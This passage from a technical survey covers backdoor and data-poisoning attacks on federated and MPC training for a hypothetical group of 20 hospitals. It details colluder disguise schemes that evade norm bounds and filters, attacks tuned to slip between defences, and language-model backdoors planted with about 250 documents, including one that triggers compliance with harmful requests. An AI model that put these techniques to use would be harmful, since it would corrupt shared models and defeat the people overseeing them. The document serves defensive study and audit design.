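The researchers also recreated the test in which each attacker scales up its update and takes part once. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than a single attacker's with the whole trigger, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who all used the whole trigger beat the single attacker by 22.8 points. A single attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The original advantage therefore came from poisoning the model four times.

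For the hospitals, then, the number of colluders matters much more than how they divide the work. The relevant figures are those after the last attack round, because a dishonest hospital can keep taking part until training ends, which would leave no honest rounds to weaken the backdoor.

### Whether splitting hides the attack

Lian and colleagues also tested the claim that a split trigger is harder to detect. They ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 against four defences, again with four attackers. This time the server chose clients at random, so a typical round included at most one attacker.

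| Defence | Whole trigger | One piece each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Norm bound with a little noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Multi-Krum (averages the updates closest to the rest) | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Every defence did better against the split trigger, and the three filters accepted the split attackers' updates slightly less often. The norm bound did badly against both attacks, even though the researchers set it at the median length of an honest update. This fits the earlier evidence that bounds do little against a persistent attacker with a trigger. Defending the hospitals would be harder, because three colluders among 20 would be 15% of the participants in every round, compared with an average of 4% here.

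Splitting the trigger did change what the model learned. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the models needed all four pieces to activate the backdoor. The attack therefore produces several triggers that each partly work, so removing one colluder would probably leave a working backdoor. None of 15 other papers that used the distributed attack in their tests had checked single pieces, and Lian and colleagues address this omission in a checklist for future studies.

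The position of the pieces also mattered. In the original attack, the four bars sit close together, and the split trigger did 9.6 points worse than the whole trigger after 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10. When the bars were moved to the four corners of the image, the split trigger did 16.6 points better than the whole trigger after the same number of rounds.

The corner version was also harder to remove. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small pattern that makes it give many images the same label, then retrains the model to ignore that pattern. With the pieces in the corners, the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time after this repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same position. With the bars close together, the split backdoor worked less often than the whole trigger, at 11.7% compared with 20.9%. The researchers don't know why the corners help. The repair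 also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some clean images, so secure aggregation doesn't prevent its use. If the hospitals train with MPC and keep the model in shares, they would have to run Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger on shares, which would take far longer than a simple accuracy test.

The finding about the number of attackers is better supported than the finding about corners. The researchers added 365 of the 875 runs after they knew the main results, and they call the evidence from these runs exploratory. The added runs include all those with corner pieces and all the repairs. Each setting was repeated only five times. All the triggers were small patches on images, and most runs used plain averaging. Results could differ for text, medical records, or attackers who adjust their updates to one another.

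### Ordinary updates with a harmful sum

Colluders can also coordinate the updates themselves. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants in which eight attackers who could send scaled-up updates reached a 50% success rate. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants to do the same. A norm bound rules out the oversized updates, so attackers gain more from extra participants and may need to coordinate.

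In the earlier logistic regression example, hospital 7 needed 40 rounds to give the corner pixel enough weight under a norm bound of 3, using its whole update for the attack each time. If three hospitals collude, each can add 1 to the corner entry and use the other entries for normal training, with a combined length of up to √(9 − 1), or about 2.8. The attack still takes 40 rounds, but each update looks much more like an honest one. If the three use their whole updates for the attack, they need only 14 rounds.

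A similarity test also becomes less useful. In the earlier FLTrust example, hospital 7's update of (3, 4, 2) got a trust score of 0.93. If three hospitals each send (3, 4, 0.67) instead, together they change the third weight by about as much, but each gets a score of 0.99.

Identical updates might look suspicious, so colluders can add differences that cancel in the sum. The RING attack described earlier does this with noise. Lian and colleagues list other schemes that shorten or rotate each malicious update while controlling the total. The norm bound still limits what such schemes can achieve. If k colluders want their updates to add up to S, each can send S/k plus a disguise cᵢ, where the disguises add up to zero. With a bound of B, the lengths must satisfy

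‖S‖²/k + ‖c₁‖² + … + ‖cₖ‖² ≤ kB².

For three hospitals and a bound of 3, the right-hand side is 27. If the harmful total has a length of 9, the first term is also 27, leaving no room for disguises. If the length is 6, the first term is 12, leaving 15 for the disguises. The colluders must therefore weaken the attack to make their updates look different.

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so colluders don't need to disguise theirs. They only have to prove that each update is within the bound. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that secure aggregation makes attacks particularly hard to detect and correct. Disguises help only against tests that run on the hidden updates inside MPC, such as SLVR or the private version of FLAME.

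The defender can check the sum of the updates instead, because splitting a poisoned update among colluders doesn't change the sum. But checking only the sum's length would reveal little. If 17 honest hospitals each send an update of length 2, their sum has a length of about 8 if the updates point in unrelated directions and 34 if they all point the same way. Three colluders can add at most 9, which is much less than the difference between those lengths.

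Testing the new shared model is more promising because it measures the full effect of the collusion, while SLVR measures one colluder's part at a time. However, the test can't show which hospitals to exclude, so the server could only discard the round. Like other accuracy tests, it also misses triggers.

There is little evidence on how well checks on the sum or on the model's behaviour work against this type of collusion. Lian and colleagues call the combination largely untested, and their own experiments did not include coordinated updates. One likely reason is that researchers designed these attacks to get past filters that inspect individual updates, and tested them against those filters. An attack that preserves the sum has no special advantage against a check on the sum, so its designers had little reason to test it against one, but such a check could still miss the attack.

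### Spreading poison across voters

In an ensemble, the attacker gains by reaching more voters. Suppose 20 hospitals vote 15 to 5 that a scan is urgent. The vote certificate described earlier is four, so an attacker would have to poison five hospitals to force a tie. The table shows the worst that 100 poisoned records could do, depending on who holds them.

| Distribution of the 100 records | Votes at risk | Worst result for "urgent" |
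|---|---|---|
| All with one owner | 1 | 14 to 6 |
| 50 with each of two owners | 2 | 13 to 7 |
| 25 with each of four owners | 4 | 11 to 9 |
| 20 with each of five owners | 5 | 10 to 10 |
| 10 with each of ten owners | 10 | 5 to 15 |

The certificate is still correct in every row because it counts poisoned owners, not poisoned records. If all 20 hospitals agree, nine of them could have replaced every scan they own, or 45% of all the data, without changing the answer. But poisoning a tiny share of the data could change the answer if the poisoned records were spread across ten or more hospitals.

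These are worst cases, because a model trained on 10 or 20 poisoned records might still vote correctly. Chaudhari and colleagues found that 100 backdoored images were enough to poison every model they attacked, but they did not report the minimum number needed. At the start of training, 20 images with a white corner raise a logistic regression model's corner weight about a fifth as fast as 100 would. Clean images do not lower that weight, so longer training could make up much of the difference.

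An outsider who can add records at many hospitals is therefore more dangerous to an ensemble than one completely dishonest hospital. The hospitals should consider how an attacker could reach several of them at once, for example through a flaw in a records system that many of them run.

### Contamination without collusion

The hospitals can all be honest and still share a source of poisoned data. Several might pay the same company to label scans, add the same public dataset to their own, or use scanners whose software puts a mark on the images. One attacker at the source can then poison the data of every hospital that uses it. Contracts and signing keys don't help, because each hospital submits the data it received in good faith.

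*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two such routes for language models. Developers collect training text from the public web, where attackers can change pages. They also buy examples for later training from outside contractors, whom attackers might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this less. The paper cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Every organisation that trained on the same copy would receive the same poison.

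A common source also undermines defences that rely on an honest majority:

- Under a norm bound, honest hospitals whose labels contain the same error reinforce an attack on common inputs instead of correcting it.
- In SLVR, committee members with contaminated labels would give higher scores to updates that teach the false pattern.
- In FLAME, the contaminated updates could form the majority group if the source reaches 11 of the 20 hospitals.
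- The adversarial training proposed by Hayes and Ohrimenko suppresses patterns that reveal which party a record came from. A pattern that ten hospitals share reveals much less.

The hospitals' description of the adversary assumed that up to three of them would coordinate and submit poisoned data. It should cover poisoned data from any three hospitals, whether or not they know about it. A compromised labelling company that serves eight hospitals would exceed that limit by itself. A 15-to-5 vote is certified against only four poisoned hospitals, so poisoning all eight could change the result.

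The hospitals can reduce the risk by using different suppliers or having their own doctors check a sample of the labels. They could also assign votes by source. If the eight hospitals that use the labelling company trained one model together, there would be 13 votes instead of 20, and the company could affect only one of them. A 10-to-3 vote would have a certificate of three, so it could withstand the company and two other poisoned voters. But those eight hospitals would then share one vote. Grouping also becomes difficult if hospitals share several suppliers in different combinations, and it doesn't protect against a source they all use, such as a shared pretrained model.

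### How few records are enough

Whether a common source can take over many votes depends on how many records it must poison at each hospital. Researchers have often described poisoning as a share of the training data. On that view, a small hospital would be easy to attack because the required share would be only a few records, while a very large dataset would dilute the poison.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict this view for language models. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

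With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is additional training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They planted a backdoor that made a model with eight billion weights comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Fine-tuning is closer to what the hospitals would do if each started from the same pretrained model.

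The result is bad for joint training, because honest data from the other 19 hospitals would not dilute hospital 7's poison much, but it may be better for ensembles. For 20 hypothetical owners with 100,000 documents each, the table compares a backdoor that requires 0.1% of the training data, as earlier work assumed, with one that requires 250 documents regardless of dataset size.

| Attacker's target | Poison required at 0.1% of the data | Poison required at a fixed 250 documents |
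|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone's data | 2,000 | 250 |
| One owner's model | 100 | 250 |
| Five owners' models | 500 | 1,250 |

If an attack's success depended on the share of records poisoned, taking five votes would require only a quarter as many poisoned records as attacking the joint model, but if it depends on the number, taking five votes requires five times as many, because each of the five models needs as many as the joint model would. The 100 records in the earlier vote example would then be far too few to force a tie. But a supplier that provides each hospital with thousands of records could easily include 250 poisoned ones in each delivery.

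The figures for several owners are an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues poisoned single models and did not measure how many of an ensemble's votes a given amount of poison would change. The figure of 250 also applies to only one kind of backdoor in language models, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples. An image classifier could need fewer, as the 100 images in Chaudhari's experiments suggest.

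The number of poisoned examples an attack needs could also depend on how the owner trains the model. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples a model processes in one training step), the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps. If so, fewer poisoned scans might be enough against a hospital that goes through its scans ten times, because its model would train on each one in ten separate steps. Their experiments did not test this.

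The clearest evidence on ensembles is Ghitu and Wicker's experiment, in which voting greatly weakened an attack that had poisoned 10% of the preference data. The data was split among 20 models, so each model probably received only about a twentieth of the poison. A supplier could avoid this dilution by sending the full amount of poison to every hospital.

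## Testing the combined defence and tracing a poisoned input afterwards

The hospitals can test a defence before any patient depends on it by dividing a public collection of chest X-rays among 20 simulated hospitals, making some of them cheat, and measuring the damage. These trials don't need encryption. MPC computes the same function as ordinary training, apart from rounding and approximations, so a defence that fails on visible data will almost certainly fail on hidden data too. Training without encryption also takes less computation, so the hospitals can repeat each trial many times.

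### A test plan

Published tests often leave out details that affect the result. Lian and colleagues checked how 15 papers had tested against split triggers. Four did not report how many clients attacked, and eight did not explain whether the attackers took part in every round or only when the server happened to pick them. Of the 19 attack studies in the same review, 12 did not measure how long the backdoor lasted after the attackers stopped.

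The review ends with a checklist for future tests. The plan below adapts it to the 20 hospitals and adds a check on small groups of patients and an attacker who knows the defence.

1. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including its thresholds. An insider could leak them.
2. Make one hospital cheat in every round, then three. Record how many poisoned updates and records they submit, because an attack can look cleverer when it only uses more poison.
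3. Try four kinds of target: ordinary scans, scans of a rare disease, scans with an added mark, and scans that share a natural feature such as a pacemaker.
4. Measure the attack success rate in the last round with attackers, and again after 100 honest rounds. A hospital may cheat until training ends, or it may discover an intruder partway through and carry on honestly.
5. If a trigger has several pieces, test every combination. Four pieces have 15 combinations, and a repair that stops the whole trigger could leave one piece working.
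6. Count the poisoned updates that the defence accepts.
7. Measure accuracy for each small group of patients, with and without the defence.
8. Run every attack without the defence, and try every trigger on a model that nobody has poisoned.
9. Repeat each trial with different random choices, and look at every result as well as the average.

Counting the updates a filter accepted helps to explain a failure, because a filter can reject most of the poisoned updates and still not stop the backdoor. When Lian and colleagues tested the FLAME filter on CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted only 22% of the updates that contained the whole trigger, but the backdoor still worked 28% of the time.

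Overall accuracy can hide harm to small groups, so each group needs enough scans for a separate test. If a model is right on 90% of 100 children's scans, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about six points in either direction.

Repeats matter because a split-trigger attack often either succeeds or fails outright, so an average success rate of 50% may not match any single run. Even five repeats are weak evidence, because if a change to the defence made no real difference, all five results would still differ in the same direction by chance about once in 16 tries.

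### What a standard set of tests found

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a common set of tests for backdoors in federated learning. The attacker controlled 10% of clients and poisoned 20 of every 64 images those clients trained on. The attack began after the model had finished its normal training and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack. The server picked ten of 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 on a set of handwritten characters.

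The table shows average attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The optimised trigger is a pattern the attacker adjusts by computer to push the model towards the wrong answer.

| Data and aggregation rule | Fixed trigger | Rare natural inputs | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Photographs, norm bound | 48.9% | 46.8% | 100% |
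| Photographs, Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Handwriting, plain averaging | 65.2% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Handwriting, norm bound | 66.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Handwriting, Krum | 0.2% | 96.5% | 100% |

The norm bound made little difference to these persistent attacks, but it did stop attackers who took part once with a greatly enlarged update, cutting their success rate from 99.4% to zero on photographs and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting. Both results agree with the earlier evidence on norm bounds. After the attack stopped, the fixed trigger on photographs kept working more than half of the time for 263 rounds with plain averaging and for 127 with the bound.

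The hospitals should try triggers on an unpoisoned model, because a trigger can work without any poisoning. On photographs, the optimised trigger worked up to 60% of the time before poisoning began. When one detector excluded 82% of the malicious updates, the trigger still worked every time. It probably works largely because of a weakness that clean models also have, which checking contributions cannot remove.

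Natural features can also act as triggers. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, call these semantic triggers and give green cars as an example. For the hospitals, a semantic trigger might be a pacemaker or an unusual implant. It has no added mark to crop out, and a search for a small artificial pattern would probably miss it. Pacemakers are common, so a norm bound should limit an attack that uses them, as it did the attack on green cars. A rare implant would be more like the rare inputs in the table. Lian and colleagues did not test semantic triggers and list them as an open problem for split attacks.

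Published success rates can also contain errors. Dao and colleagues found one attack whose released code used pixel values that no real image could have, and fixing this made the attack much weaker. Another attack used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. In their own paper, Dao and colleagues write that the best detector reduced the success rate of the attack on rare inputs to below 20%, but their results table gives 35.4%.

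Results for the same defence can vary widely between tests. FLAME's designers reported attack success rates below 5%. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, Lian and colleagues measured 28% with four malicious clients among 100, and Dao and colleagues measured 84% with ten. The 20 hospitals should expect harder conditions than in either test, because their attackers take part in every round.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

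A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against attackers who don't adapt to it. Fenaux and colleagues instead gave their attacker the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest client's update before the attacker submitted its own. In groups of 20 clients, they broke 13 defences using at most four malicious clients, and in some cases only one.

Their explanation depends on how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters and bounds work best against distant updates. A small change to the weights may get past them, but the organiser can often undo it by briefly training the model on trusted clean data afterwards. An attacker therefore aims for a distance between these two ranges. If a filter stops updates more than 2 units from the honest average and clean training removes backdoors from updates within 1.5 units, an attack at 1.8 units survives both. If clean training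 worked up to 2.5 units, the two defences would leave no gap.

Fenaux and colleagues combined three existing filters with clean training. None of their attacks, which used up to eight malicious clients among 20, defeated any of these combinations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the gap can close completely, which is still a conjecture.

Clean training also needs a fair amount of trusted data. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used 2,000 images, almost as many as the average client held. When Lian and colleagues tried ordinary clean training with only 100 images, the backdoors remained. The procedures differed in other ways, so the number of images may not fully explain the different results. For the hospitals, the trusted scans should also include children and patients with rare diseases, since extra training on ordinary adult scans could weaken what the model has learned about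 other patients.

An attacker may not need to know the aggregation rule. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, tested an attacker who sees only the shared model after each round. The attacker uses the model to estimate whether its last contribution had any effect, then adjusts how closely the next one resembles an honest update. Across two datasets and nine robust aggregation rules, this raised the attack success rate by an average of 47%.

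### What carries over to hidden updates

Dao and colleagues assumed a trusted server that sees every update unencrypted. The filters that Fenaux and colleagues combined with clean training also examine individual updates, as do most robust aggregation rules. Under secure aggregation, the hospitals could use these defences only by running them inside MPC.

A norm bound carries over, as does clean training, which needs only the finished model. The hospitals could combine the two, but they would have to test the combination themselves because it is not one of the three that withstood every attack.

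Secure aggregation also hides the honest updates from the attacker, so the attacks by Fenaux and colleagues are stronger than those the hospitals would face. The attack by McGaughey and colleagues is unaffected because it needs only the shared model. MPC training would prevent this attack if the servers kept the model in shares until training ended.

### Committing to data for a later audit

Some poisoning will get past any set of tests, so the hospitals should prepare to investigate wrong predictions. The obvious difficulty is that a dishonest hospital could hand clean scans to the investigators in place of the poisoned ones it used in training. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, describe a system called Arc that prevents this. It works as follows:

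1. Before training, each hospital sends the servers shares of its scans and a commitment to them. The servers check that the two match.
2. After training, the servers commit to the model and to the random numbers they used, then sign the full list of commitments. Each hospital confirms that its own commitment is on the list and signs it too.
3. When a doctor uses the model, the answer comes with a receipt. It contains the signed list and new commitments to the doctor's scan and the answer.
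4. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the doctor can submit the scan, the answer and the receipt for an audit. The hospitals submit shares of their scans again, and the servers check them against the commitments. If a hospital's scans have changed, the check fails and identifies that hospital.
5. The servers run an audit program from a list that everyone agreed beforehand, and give the doctor only the result.

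An audit requires a receipt for a real prediction, so nobody can use one to explore the hospitals' data at will. A participant who tries to disrupt the audit reveals its identity.

The check has to be fast because it covers every scan, so it compares polynomials at a random point, like the proofs for hidden updates. If a hospital's data is (3, −2, 1), the hospital forms the polynomial

g(x) = 3x − 2x² + x³,

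and commits to it. The commitment has the same small size however long the data is. During the audit, the servers pick a random point, say 4, and calculate 12 − 32 + 64 = 44 from their shares. The hospital must prove that the polynomial it committed to also equals 44 at that point. If it had changed −2 to 2, the shares would give 108. The servers need only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which each can do without contacting the others. A random mask keeps the value 44 hidden.

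Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with two older kinds of commitment. The table gives times for three passively secure servers on a local network. The researchers extrapolated some of the larger figures.

| Task | Weights in the model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by hash-based commitments | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 3,000 | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
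| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
| Photographs | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| Questions about text | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Predictions slow down more, because producing the receipt takes at least ten times as long as the prediction. The delay is still only a few seconds to a few minutes. A receipt was 720 bytes in the tests and would be somewhat larger with 20 hospitals.

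Arc requires every hospital to keep its training scans for as long as audits are possible, which may conflict with rules on deleting patients' data. It also gives the finished model to its owners unencrypted, because storing shares of it securely for years is complicated. Committing to a dataset prevents a hospital from changing its labels later, but doesn't check that they are correct.

### Finding the responsible hospital

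The audit still needs a program that connects a wrong answer to a hospital. Arc can score individual records or whole datasets, and scoring whole datasets reveals less about patients. It scores a dataset by unlearning, in which the servers briefly retrain the model to forget one hospital's scans and check whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. They repeat this for every hospital. The method has trouble when hospitals collude, because if two of them hold the same poison, the backdoor still works after the model forgets one copy.

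*UTrace*, a later design for MPC training, avoids this by comparing directions. The servers save the model at several points t during training. Each training record z pushes the weights in some direction, and there is also a direction that would make the wrong answer ẑ more likely. The record's score is

s(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(∇ℓ(θₜ; z), ∇ℓ(θₜ; ẑ)),

where θₜ is the saved model, ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that point, and ∇ℓ gives the direction for each example. Records that push strongly towards the wrong answer score highest. A record's score doesn't depend on whether another hospital has a copy, so colluders can't shield one another in this way.

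A hospital's score is the average of its k highest-scoring records. Suppose hospital 7 has 1,000 scans. Ten are poisoned and score 0.9, and the rest score zero. The average over all its scans is 0.009, which is too low to notice, but the average of the top ten is 0.9. The researchers found that k = 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10.

The tests of both methods used ten data owners. The table shows what share of the owners with poisoned data each method identified, using thresholds meant to flag honest owners only 0.1% of the time.

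| Attack | Unlearning, one poisoned owner | Unlearning, four | *UTrace*, one poisoned owner | *UTrace*, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels on one kind of image | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Chosen images, correct labels | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger, correct labels | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Both methods traced the visible trigger well, although unlearning falsely accused up to 2.5% of honest owners. They were much worse at tracing attacks that leave the labels correct and change the images only slightly. Even then, the scores can help investigators decide which owner to check first. For the attack on chosen images, *UTrace* always ranked a poisoned owner first, even when no owner's score passed the threshold. With four poisoned owners among ten, a random ranking would put a poisoned owner first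 40% of the time.

With active security on a local network, preparing the records for tracing took 1,372 hours (57 days) for CIFAR-10. Tracing each complaint then took about three and a half minutes, or more than six hours over a long-distance connection. Preparing for unlearning took twice as long, but the servers then keep compressed records of how each scan affected the model, so the hospitals can delete the scans.

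### What an audit misses

An audit begins only when somebody notices a wrong answer. If the model labels an urgent scan "routine", the patient may get worse without anyone suspecting the model. The hospitals are more likely to catch such errors if doctors re-read a random sample of the scans labelled routine. If they re-read 2% and an attack affects 50 patients a year, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If it affects ten, the chance is 18%. A targeted attack on two or three patients would probably go unnoticed.

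False blame is a serious problem because most wrong answers have nothing to do with poisoning. If the 0.1% rate applied to each hospital in each audit, 1,000 audits of ordinary mistakes would produce about 20 false accusations. Hospitals with unusual patients face a greater risk. When the model misreads a child's scan, the records that influenced it most may well come from the children's hospital. The tests in *UTrace* reveal little about this risk because each owner had almost the same mix of image types.

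Even when an audit correctly identifies a hospital whose data was poisoned, that hospital may not be to blame, because a labelling company or an intruder may have altered the data. If several hospitals share the responsibility, an audit may identify only one, and a model retrained without that hospital's data could still have the backdoor. The hospitals should therefore treat a high score as a reason to inspect records, look for shared suppliers and test the retrained model with the same trigger, but not as enough evidence to expel anyone.

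### A plan for the 20 hospitals

SafeNet is the best starting point for these hospitals, because its vote certificates hold even for backdoors that no test can find. The other checks support it in this order:

1. Agree on the adversary. The hospitals allow for three poisoned participants and one corrupt server out of four. They make sure that no labelling company serves more than three of them. The remaining risk is a fourth poisoned hospital, a second corrupt server or a shared source they have overlooked.
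2. Fix the inputs. Each hospital registers one key and signs commitments to its scans and its model. This prevents duplicate votes and later substitutions. The data can still be false, and an intruder with access to the key can still sign.
3. Check the format. Each hospital trains its own model and submits it in shares with some validation scans. Four actively secure servers check that every pixel and label is valid. Well-formed poison passes.
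4. Remove very poor models. Suppose honest models are 90% accurate. If three hospitals mislabel all their validation scans, an honest model still scores about 76%, so a threshold of 65% leaves a reasonable margin. An accurate model with a backdoor passes.
5. Vote, and release only answers with a certificate of at least three. That takes 14 votes if all 20 models take part. Doctors read the other scans without the model's help. A disease that only one hospital knows can still produce a confident wrong answer.
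6. Run the test plan before launch, with attackers who know the threshold and the voting rule. Attacks that nobody thought of remain.
7. Re-read a random sample of routine scans after launch. This may miss attacks on a few patients.
8. Investigate wrong answers. Arc would need changes for this, because SafeNet keeps its models in shares.

Releasing only well-supported answers modestly increases the doctors' workload. If honest models are 90% accurate and make mistakes independently, about 0.2% of scans go to a doctor when every hospital is honest. Three dishonest hospitals that always vote for the wrong answer can raise this to about 8%. Real models often make the same mistakes, so both figures would be higher in practice.

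The rule also changes how the hospitals should investigate a wrong answer. If the answer had a certificate of at least three, three poisoned participants could not have caused it. Either honest models made an ordinary mistake or the attack was larger than the hospitals had assumed. The investigators should therefore find out which models voted for the answer and what the hospitals that trained them have in common, such as software, a supplier or a pretrained model.

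This plan fails if the hospitals have too few scans to train useful models separately. They would then have to train one model together. MPC would be better for this than federated learning, because attackers would get no feedback between rounds and the servers could trace individual records afterwards. The hospitals could add outlier tests, clean training and a search for triggers before release, but none of these gives a proven limit on what one dishonest hospital can do.
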